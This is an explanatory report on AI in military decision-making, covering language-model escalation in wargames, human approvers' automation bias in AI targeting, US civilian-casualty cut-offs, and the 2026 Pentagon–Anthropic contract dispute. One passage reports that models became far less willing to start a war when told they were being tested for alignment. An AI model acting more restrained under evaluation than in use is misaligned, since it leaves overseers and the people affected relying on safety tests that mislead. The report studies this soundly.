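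The rewards for escalating also differed. In Payne's 2025 scenarios, escalating was no better on average than negotiating. In the nuclear games, the more escalatory action gained territory, and in Touchent's game a launch guaranteed victory. Models escalated more when the set-up rewarded escalation more. Other things also changed between these experiments, so the pattern doesn't prove that the rewards caused the difference, but it suggests that the stated goal matters a great deal. In some scenarios, Payne also told the attacking side that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that line as a reason to press on.

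Even so, the goal didn't determine the answer for every model. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when its side was level or ahead, but launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs even when its side was far ahead, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 7 percent. A test of one version is therefore a poor guide to another, even within the same family.

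Touchent's main finding is that language affected how often the model launched. With its side far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The language of the reasoning seemed to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the analysis in English, the launch rate rose to 93 percent. When the instruction was to analyse in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral duty or the loss of life, although the prompt mentioned neither.

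The effect of language on escalation varies by model and scenario. French made models slightly more likely to escalate in Payne's border dispute. In Touchent's game, French reduced Sonnet's launch rate from 40 percent to zero when Sonnet's side was far ahead, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53 percent to 100 percent. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83 percent of runs whatever the language.

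### Estimating a model's hidden weights

A language model has no visible weight on civilian harm, but researchers can estimate one by varying the facts of a case and recording how the answer changes. Chupilkin (2025) did this in *The Prompt War* with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and five possible military interventions. The model gave 64,000 answers on a scale from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

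High domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Each of the main costs lowered it by roughly 5 to 10 points, and civilian deaths had the smallest effect among them. The sizes of these effects depend on the levels that Chupilkin chose. A high chance of victory meant at least 70 percent and a low one at most 30 percent. High civilian deaths meant at least 10,000 and low ones at most 5,000. A contrast between 10,000 deaths and 50 might have moved the score much more.

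Chupilkin's follow-up, *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), covers the newest models in any of these experiments. It asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whether to start a full-scale war, and described success, support and costs only as "low" or "high". This time, civilian victims had the second-largest effect, behind the chance of success. Newer models may give more weight to civilian harm, or the vaguer wording may have made the harm seem larger. It isn't possible to tell which from these two experiments.

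Chupilkin then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. Across 12,800 judgements, the average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. The average for Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. With the added sentence, models mostly gave less weight to the chance of success and to public support. They did not consistently give more weight to civilians.

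If a supplier's safety test makes its purpose obvious, the model may look more restrained than it will be in ordinary use, when a planner asks it for options. The test would need a version that looks like routine staff work. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

### Ways to reduce escalation

If one sentence can change the answers this much, users may be able to choose sentences that make a model more careful. Elbaum and Panter tested this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in the crisis designed by Rivera and colleagues. They changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Separately, they required the model to write its private thoughts on a given subject before it acted. They ran each version ten times.

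| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflect on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 percent. Asking it to think about de-escalation worked much better, and nuclear actions disappeared from all ten runs.

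A lower temperature probably helps because it makes unlikely choices rarer, and in this crisis the most violent actions were unlikely choices. If a model's most likely answer were a strike, lowering the temperature would make it recommend a strike almost every time. Models that answer consistently aren't necessarily cautious. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

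Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one small model in one scenario. They reply that Mistral-7B was a hard test because its developers had done less to train it against harmful answers. This is fair, and Chupilkin's results suggest that short instructions still have large effects on much newer models. But even with the best instructions, the escalation scores in Elbaum and Panter's simulations rose over the 14 days, though they started lower. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

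An instruction to consider de-escalation can make a model more careful, but a sentence about national survival or a shrinking opportunity to act can undo some of that effect. A planner under pressure might add such a sentence simply because it is true.

### From role-play to a real staff

None of these experiments shows how often a model would recommend escalation to a working headquarters. A staff would give the model intelligence reports, rules of engagement and a commander's intent, then ask for several plans and question them, whereas a multiple-choice test has it pick one answer. Jensen and colleagues note that their list of answers leaves out sending private signals to the other side, consulting allies and asking for more information, any of which a good adviser might suggest first. They also warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from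 the plain version they tested.

Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game because several models refused when asked directly whether to launch. Payne left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the 2025 experiment because it often declined to make military decisions. Such refusals would protect an officer who asked a public chatbot directly whether to launch. But a version that a supplier has adapted for military planning might not refuse, and any model could contribute to an escalating plan without being asked that question.

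Most of the studies also lack a human baseline. Without one, it's hard to judge whether choosing a nuclear threat in a fifth of answers is reckless. The scenarios are tense by design, and some officers might make the same choice. Jensen and colleagues recommend giving their scenarios to experts, which would also show how often experts contradict one another.

The comparisons within each experiment are a better guide to real use than the overall rates. In these comparisons, models changed their advice when the language, the deadline or a sentence of context changed, even though the facts of the crisis stayed the same. Real staffs vary all three without thinking of them as settings that could affect the advice. A model that answers the same question inconsistently in a test would probably also be inconsistent in a headquarters, where questions are longer and less tidy.

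The rates also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were recent when Chupilkin tested them, but by December 2026 neither was its maker's newest model. A command that needs current rates would have to test its own system, with its own documents and instructions. It could reuse crises from past exercises, ask each question many times and have officers write down their own plans first. That would show whether the software recommends escalation more often than the staff it advises. A further round could show whether officers change their plans after reading its advice.

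## Can a human approver correct what the machine proposes?

On 11 March 2026, in the second week of the Iran campaign, Admiral Cooper released a video praising the AI tools his forces were using. According to DefenseScoop, those forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets. Cooper promised that people would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot". He also said the tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported on a Washington hearing that September where critics doubted that people could keep up.

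An officer who approves every proposal still makes every final decision, so Cooper's promise could be literally true and protect nobody. To correct a bad proposal, the officer considering the launcher strike needs time to examine it and some information from outside the database behind it. The officer also needs the authority to refuse without first proving the software wrong, and access to the plans that the program rejected or ranked lower.

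Having only some of these may not be enough. In Minab, an analyst had noted changes at the school in a system that the strike's planners never saw, so an extra hour with the same information might not have helped them.

### Seconds per decision

The time a reviewer has for each proposal depends on how many proposals arrive and how many people review them. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that US Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. The table shows how long a reviewer could spend on each decision if everyone on the team did nothing else.

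| People reviewing | One reviewer per decision | Two reviewers per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 seconds | – |
| 5 | 18 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 20 | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Some members of a team of 20 would probably be watching sensors or talking to the firing units instead of reviewing strikes. If only five could approve a strike, each would have 18 seconds per decision. A headquarters would need about 167 reviewers to allow ten minutes per decision at the same overall rate.

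The figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is an ambition, and many of those decisions would be easy dismissals. The pace in Iran was much slower. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds across the whole force, and staffs could prepare much of that target list before the war began.

The 20 and 2,000 in the table are also roughly the staff sizes in the comparison of Maven exercises with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With the same output and a hundredth of the people, each target gets a hundredth of the human working time. This need not mean less judgement if the software took over only the searching and copying, although people who copy coordinates by hand sometimes notice that one is wrong.

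Reports from Gaza describe even shorter reviews. An Israeli officer quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, adding no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, 50 targets would take about 17 minutes, so lack of time may not fully explain the short reviews. Officers also considered most people on the list too unimportant to deserve longer, according to accounts that Fortune (2024) relays but could not verify. They mainly confirmed that the target was a man, a check that cannot detect when the software has listed the wrong man.

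These accounts are disputed. The Israeli military says its analysts had to examine each target independently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, it attributes the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels that its commanders accepted. If so, the important decision was what confidence level to accept, and commanders made it before any officer saw a name.

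### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

The Israeli officer's account suggests automation bias. Two experiments with military participants found less of it than many critics expect.

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting tool and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the expected collateral damage was high. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when it deserves trust. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information.

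Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. Participants knew that nobody would die, and comparing approval rates shows whom they trusted, not how often they would catch an error. Factors other than the software also influenced them. According to a reader's comment below Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

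Kahn and colleagues tested whether people catch errors. In May 2025, they showed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, pictures of aircraft and asked them to judge whether each was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. The cadets had five practice rounds, then ten scored rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. After answering, a cadet usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

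The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. The AI was wrong in only about half of those rounds. When its advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

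Even the cadets followed roughly one wrong recommendation in twelve, on a task where they could see the right answer for themselves. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture. An officer whose only evidence is the software's own summary is more like a participant in those harder rounds.

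Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice 44.4 percent of the time and the public 45.1 percent, but these figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The researchers counted any unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection. They analysed 516 cadet rounds, close to the 524 expected if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). That total would include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet whose correct first answer matched the advice would seem to count as having rejected it. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

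Cadets in the experiment changed their answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6 percent from one described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or a program made almost no difference. The "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. The researchers take the cadets' greater willingness to follow it as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. A supplier's claim that a tool is well tested could therefore make officers more willing to follow it, whether or not the tool is reliable.

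A human approver who rejects a machine's correct advice can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

### A little knowledge, and very good software

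The public sample came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). The participants were not soldiers or officials, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because identifying aircraft is a junior task. The later West Point results cast some doubt on that, since cadets made fewer than half as many errors of this kind.

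Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. These figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't measure error alone. Still, the pattern fits Horowitz and Kahn's theory that people with a little knowledge trust AI most because they know what it can do but not where it fails.

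People also make more automation-bias errors with a program that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. Someone who has seen 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to check the next one closely.

Suppose one program is wrong in 10 percent of its proposals and its users catch half of the errors. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 errors get through. A better program is wrong in 3 percent, but its users have relaxed and catch only a fifth of the errors, so 24 get through. The better program is still safer, but its safety comes almost entirely from the software, and an official would be wrong to call the human check the main safeguard.

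The remaining errors may also be harder to see. The U.S. Air Force has tested AI planning tools in a series of experiments called DASH, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the tools' mistakes tended to be subtle, so a person needed more expertise to correct them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes a test in which two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who gave each solution ten seconds would need almost 17 hours to read one company's output. At this scale, an approver can't be shown every rejected option, so someone has to decide which few are worth showing.

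### Checking before the last moment

If the final approver is a weak check, armed forces can add stronger ones earlier in the process. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human overrides are the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short and the decision is often irreversible.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, makes the legal case for earlier checks. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, Wolf argues, applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian in danger. Using the reported design of Lavender as an illustration, Wolf separates these stages:

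- deciding which groups of people or objects are lawful targets;
- choosing a method for sorting people into targets and non-targets, such as software or a soldier's observation;
- choosing the features that the method will look for;
- sorting the individuals;
- finding and identifying the chosen person at the time of the attack.

A soldier who meets an enemy in uniform usually has to make only one identification, but a system that first lists a person as a target and later searches for them has to get both steps right. If each step were 90 percent accurate and the errors were independent, only 81 percent of strikes would be aimed at the right person. An officer who rechecks the name on the list does not catch errors in the search.

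Wolf accepts that precautions have military drawbacks. If the same staff spend more time on each target, they review fewer targets, and a stricter standard for listing people lets more real fighters escape. The law requires feasible precautions, which leaves room to weigh these drawbacks. Wolf's argument is legal and does not measure how many errors each precaution would prevent.

### Changing what the approver sees and does

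One of several remedies that would change the approval itself is to show the approver how uncertain the system is, as the 91 percent score for the launcher already does. Such a score does not reflect how old the image is or how many people are in the shops, so it helps only if the approver understands it and can check it against other intelligence.

Explanations have a mixed record. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion to the software and, according to the researchers, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users assess the output critically and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can instead increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong target could be worse than no explanation.

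A headquarters could also require a written reason for each approval. Requiring the officer to cite evidence for the strike from a source other than the software would at least expose cases in which no such evidence existed. Without that requirement, officers in a hurry would soon learn to paste the same sentence each time. None of the experiments above tested this remedy. The aircraft experiments required participants to answer before seeing the advice, which may have helped them resist wrong recommendations, but the benefit is unknown because no group saw the advice first.

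Requiring slower review of the most harmful strikes would put scarce time where it might save the most lives, but it would leave less time for the rest unless the team had more staff or fewer proposals. Suppose a team of 20 receives 1,000 proposals an hour and flags the 50 with the highest casualty estimates. Two people spend ten minutes on each, which uses 1,000 of the team's 1,200 working minutes. That leaves 200 minutes for the other 950 proposals, or less than 13 seconds each.

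The hasty group could include mistakes like the one in Minab, where staff had no reason to expect civilian casualties. The slow procedure would therefore need triggers besides expected civilian casualties, such as an old record or a conflict between two sources.

Shereshevsky and the law professor Yuval Shany have explored restrictions that go further than a slower procedure. One would presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Another would allow such strikes only against high-value targets. They worry that software lets an army attack many more lawful targets than it could once have found. An approver who judges each proposal correctly cannot prevent this, because no single proposal is wrong. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define, and that a fixed threshold might encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

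### Training

The West Point results suggest that training might help. Cadets learn about AI as part of their education, and they scored higher than the public on every measure of AI knowledge and experience. But they also did better when practicing the aircraft task, getting 77 percent correct compared with the public's 52 percent, and they took part three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups, though they say they cannot prove that training caused it. A better test would randomly assign some officers to a course and compare how many wrong recommendations each group followed.

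In 2026, instructors were developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for Maven operators, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to soldiers, a short course that teaches them to use Maven but not to recognise its failures could increase their reliance on it.

The 18th Airborne Corps has a more demanding exercise, named "1,000 decisions an hour" after the Army's goal. AFCEA reports that every 90 days, Corps members test the algorithms and ask whether they need retooling, while observers watch analysts as the software labels objects. This tests the analysts and the software together, in conditions similar to those they work in. The organisers could add a few false targets without warning and record how many the analysts reject. They could also test whether people overlook a danger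 because the software gave no alert, which the West Point experiment could not measure. Some of Maven's users reportedly made a similar mistake before Minab by expecting it to flag old records.

### Unaided staffs make mistakes too

Supporters of these tools can reply that human staffs approved bad targets long before AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 U.S. air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and note that mistakes persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Supporters can also cite the third DASH experiment, in which the U.S. Air Force judged 97 percent of the best software's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute, and the people took about 19 minutes.

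The comparison is between the best program and typical human performance, and a tactically valid plan can still endanger civilians. Even so, it is a fair reason not to assume that an unaided staff is the safe alternative. Replacing a person's poor plan with a program's better one could prevent harm even if nobody corrected the program.

But this argument supports the software, not Cooper's assurance. Trained staffs with hours or days to check a target have attacked an embassy and a hospital, so an officer with a minute is unlikely to catch every similar error in a machine's list. Software errors can also repeat in a way that one tired analyst's misreading of a building does not. A model that mistakes water trucks for launchers will do so in every town, and each approver will see only one of the trucks.

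## Who sets the limits: ministers, commanders and software suppliers

An officer who sees one strike at a time cannot correct a setting that affects every strike in a campaign. In the United States, elected leaders and senior commanders have the formal power to choose such settings, but their orders cover only some of the numbers in the software. In 2026, the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers went to court after the company insisted on its own limits.

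### The formal chain of authority

Under the 2015 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the President and the Defense Secretary set each operation's collateral damage thresholds, including the casualty cut-off value, and decide who may approve which of its strikes. They do so mainly through the rules of engagement. If they give no guidance, the head of a combatant command, such as Central Command, may set thresholds, which must comply with the law of war and any other national guidance.

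A President may set a lower cut-off for expected civilian casualties than the law requires. The Joint Chiefs describe their method as a way to accommodate policy limits that are stricter than the law, for example because of a foreign partner's sensitivities. A cut-off of zero in one country and 30 in another may therefore reflect different policies rather than different readings of the law.

People further down the chain choose other thresholds. The Joint Staff maintains the instruction that contains the 10 percent limit on serious wounds and the 1 percent limit on structural damage. Either limit can end an assessment before anyone estimates casualties. The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness calculates the hazard radius of each weapon. Each combatant command sets its own requirements for identifying a target.

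These choices can bring more strikes under the President's cut-off even when the number itself stays the same. Suppose the shops stand 50 metres from the launcher and the group, after new tests, raises a bomb's hazard radius from 40 to 60 metres. Before the change, analysts found no civilian building inside the hazard area, rated the strike "low" and stopped. Now they have to continue the assessment, and they may finish with a casualty estimate so high that only a general can approve the strike.

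### Cut-off values from 2003 to 2017

The Pentagon has usually kept its cut-offs secret. "There are numbers," Colonel Steve Warren, then a US Army spokesman, told the writer Nick McDonell in Baghdad in 2016. Warren said they were secret because an enemy could exploit them. The public figures come from leaks, a declassified investigation and unnamed officials. Most of these figures appear in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* and McDonell's Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Civilian casualties are not inevitable*.

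| Campaign | Reported cut-off | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, after the 2003 invasion | 30 | BuzzFeed News, Defense Daily |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 | BuzzFeed News |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, March 2015 | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq, by 2016 | 5 | BuzzFeed News |
| Iraq and Syria, December 2016 | Up to 10 | Los Angeles Times |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 | Los Angeles Times |

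Several cut-offs could apply at once in the same war, so a single figure can be misleading. According to BuzzFeed News, special operations forces, other US forces and the wider coalition could each have their own, and so could individual operations. An intelligence official recalled a soldier in a special operations drone unit saying they could fire as long as the number was "under 10". At the time, the Obama administration said publicly that it sought to avoid any civilian casualties.

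McDonell wrote that the number varied by region for political reasons. Civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government, whereas Iraq's government was asking for more aggressive support against the Islamic State group, which the Pentagon considered a greater threat than the Taliban. The greater threat is a proper reason for a higher limit, since the law weighs harm against military advantage. Relations with a host government are not part of that test, though they can justify extra restraint. The different limits meant that a family in Kandahar might have had more protection than a similar family in Mosul.

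Commanders do not necessarily expect to reach a high cut-off. McDonell multiplied the 4,589 strikes that the coalition acknowledged in 2016 by a cut-off of 10 and got 45,890 tolerated deaths. Airwars counted at least 2,831 deaths and the US military had confirmed 220, so McDonell's figure is a poor estimate of actual deaths. McDonell acknowledged that planners usually expected no civilian casualties.

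Accounts differ on when cut-offs began, mainly because some writers date the term and others the practice. Defense Daily traces the practice to the Central Command conference some months after October 2001, followed by a limit of 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" was in use by 2011, the year Dorsey gives for the start of the US cut-offs. Leaked documents cited by BuzzFeed News also give a limit of 30 for Iraq in 2003, so the practice predates 2011 by at least eight years.

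### Who could go above the number

A strike above the cut-off could need approval from the head of the air operations centre, the combatant commander, the Defense Secretary or even the President. During the campaign against the Islamic State, approval could come very quickly for urgent strikes, but discussions could take hours when there was no hurry. Peter Gersten, the task force's deputy commander for operations, told Defense Daily that his superior, General Sean MacFarland, eventually told him to stop calling him and to call Central Command directly. Gersten recalled that Central Command always approved urgent requests, and he took this as an instruction to use his own judgement of proportionality. The effective limit for urgent strikes may therefore have been what Gersten thought acceptable, regardless of the number the President had approved.

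The cut-off also served as a standard for judging strikes afterwards. In March 2015, an attack on an Islamic State checkpoint near Hatra in northern Iraq probably killed four civilians, including a child. BuzzFeed News reports that the strike violated a cut-off of zero. But a cut-off limits the casualties planners expect, so the four deaths prove a violation only if the planners should have foreseen at least one.

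At the end of 2016, the United States relaxed its rules of engagement. In March 2017, a one-star general at a camp in Erbil approved the Mosul strike, which killed more than 100 civilians.

### The removal in 2018

The Pentagon stopped using casualty cut-off values in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily in 2021 that the department had not found them "either effective or useful". Howard's colleagues described the change as a lesson from the war against the Islamic State. None of them supplied data showing that strikes without a cut-off had gone at least as well as strikes with one.

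People who served in or studied that war give different reasons why the number might have been useless. Gersten objected that it could not account for confusion and split-second timing. Garlasco, the former targeting analyst, distrusted the estimates behind it. If the Pentagon accepted Gersten's objection, it would have reason to drop the number, but Garlasco's objection is at least as good a reason to fix the estimates as to drop the number.

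Although the cut-off has ended, rules of engagement still limit which strikes each officer can approve, based on tolerance levels for civilian casualties. The practical difference may be that these levels now have no common name or fixed place in the published method, which makes them harder for outsiders to ask about.

Garlasco saw the cut-off's replacement as civilian harm mitigation, a broader approach that runs from training and planning through casualty tracking to investigations, payments to victims and changes in tactics. Even with good training, an officer looking at a casualty estimate of four still needs to know whether to call a superior, which the cut-off determined. In 2021, officials were discussing whether to bring back a numerical limit or adopt a measure without a number. Holewinski, who valued the cut-off because it forced a discussion, expected the policy then in preparation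 to deal mostly with investigations and compensation.

Commanders have gained more discretion since 2025. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Pete Hegseth, the new Defense Secretary, had loosened limits on air strikes and special operations raids outside conventional war zones and given commanders more authority to approve them. By the time of the Iran campaign, the Pentagon had removed the numerical threshold and weakened its replacement, the civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff. It has not published the approval levels for that campaign, so outsiders cannot tell whether a strike expected to kill four civilians needed approval from a general or a major.

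### Defaults that no minister sees

Integrators and software contractors usually set the confidence threshold a program must reach before it marks a launcher on the map, since rules of engagement do not specify one. Integrators fit an AI model into a military organisation's systems and procedures. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, who study AI in decisions to use force, argue that this often neglected group is important because it connects a system's developers with its users.

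A small change to a default can alter how carefully officers work. For example, six reviewers might have an hour to check a model's detections. With the confidence cut-off at 90 percent, the map shows 120 possible launchers, and each gets three minutes of one reviewer's time. If a contractor lowers the default to 80 percent so that the system misses fewer real launchers, the map shows 360 and each gets one minute, although nobody has ordered shorter reviews.

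Whether a high cut-off is cautious also depends on what the model is looking for. It is cautious for targets such as launchers because it hides doubtful detections. But it can also hide civilians. If a map shows only detections above 90 percent, it would omit a figure in a doorway that the model rates as 85 percent likely to be a person. An integrator who applied the same high cut-off to every kind of object would screen out doubtful launchers but also leave likely civilians off the map.

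Older procedures offer a partial model for controlling such choices. In the 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave their targeting staff oversight of automated tools for estimating collateral damage, to keep the software consistent with policy and training. The technical group on munitions had to validate any tool that displays or calculates a hazard radius. It also had to accredit tools that estimate how much one building shields another, because ordinary line-of-sight software may misrepresent how a weapon and its fuse behave.

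These rules apply to the casualty estimate but do not explicitly cover the confidence cut-off for detections, the weights that rank plans or the list of actions a tool may propose. Combatant commands set the requirements for identifying a target, and a command could decide that this power includes setting the confidence cut-off. But no public contract or policy appears to specify who must approve these settings or who must be told when a supplier changes one.

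Safeguards can have the same gap. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir added features that flag inconsistent intelligence. A supplier that can add such a check can presumably adjust how easily it triggers, and flagging fewer targets makes the product faster. If a general must sign an order to raise a casualty limit from 5 to 10, it seems odd for a software update with a similar effect on civilians to need no signature. A command could close much of this gap by listing the settings that affect civilian harm and naming an officer to approve each change.

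### Anthropic's two restrictions

Suppliers can also set limits through contracts that forbid certain uses of their products. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude language models in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The fullest public account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

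Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a clause of this kind into every department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law had not been written to address.

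Neither of the disputed restrictions would have protected the people in the shops beside the launcher. The strike is not autonomous, because an officer presses "approve", and neither restriction included a casualty limit or a rule for ranking plans. If the button were "cancel" instead, and the strike went ahead unless someone pressed it, the same software might fall under the ban. The dispute was therefore more about whether a company may decide any part of how the armed forces use its product than about how much civilian harm is acceptable.

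Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

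Anthropic refused. On the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government allowed up to six months for the changeover, so Claude could still be in military systems when the Iran campaign began on the 28th.

### The case for the Pentagon

The argument from democratic control is that voters elect the President, who appoints the Defense Secretary, and Congress writes the laws that bind them both, while nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a company that forbids a lawful use of force replaces a public decision with a private one, and the next company might forbid something that most citizens want their army to do. Hegseth put it more harshly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

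Another, practical argument does not depend on anyone's motives: a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will carry out its instructions. Joel Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, which addresses the California ruling. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

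The best evidence for this worry is Emil Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders suggested that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two restrictions. An officer would then have had to call a company for permission, whereas Gersten had once called Central Command at night for permission to exceed a casualty limit. Even people who share Anthropic's concerns might be uncomfortable with that arrangement in wartime.

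Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. This evidence is weaker. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record does not show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Nobody at Anthropic was shown to have tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

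### The case for the supplier

Anthropic replies that refusing to supply a product for some purpose is different from commanding an army. Amodei publicly acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government would still be free to build an autonomous weapon with another company's model, so the decision would remain with elected officials.

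A maker may also know things about its product that the customer does not. Amodei wrote that the restrictions came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. A manufacturer can warn that its rocket fuel is unsafe above a certain temperature without claiming a place in the chain of command. This argument works better for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Amodei's objection was partly that the law had fallen behind. Updating the law is Congress's job, and a company that does it by contract invites the complaint about unelected executives.

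A supplier's refusal has more power when the customer cannot easily switch to another supplier. Michael later conceded that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he describes a plan to use several. A company whose product is the only one on a classified network can disrupt an operation by withdrawing it. With three competing models installed, one supplier's refusal is mostly an inconvenience, and the charge that it amounts to a veto is much weaker.

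### Two courts, two answers

A soldier can break a contractual limit and the software will still work, but if training has made the model refuse a task, the soldier gets no answer, whatever the contract allows. The two courts that ruled on the dispute gave contractual and trained-in limits very different weight.

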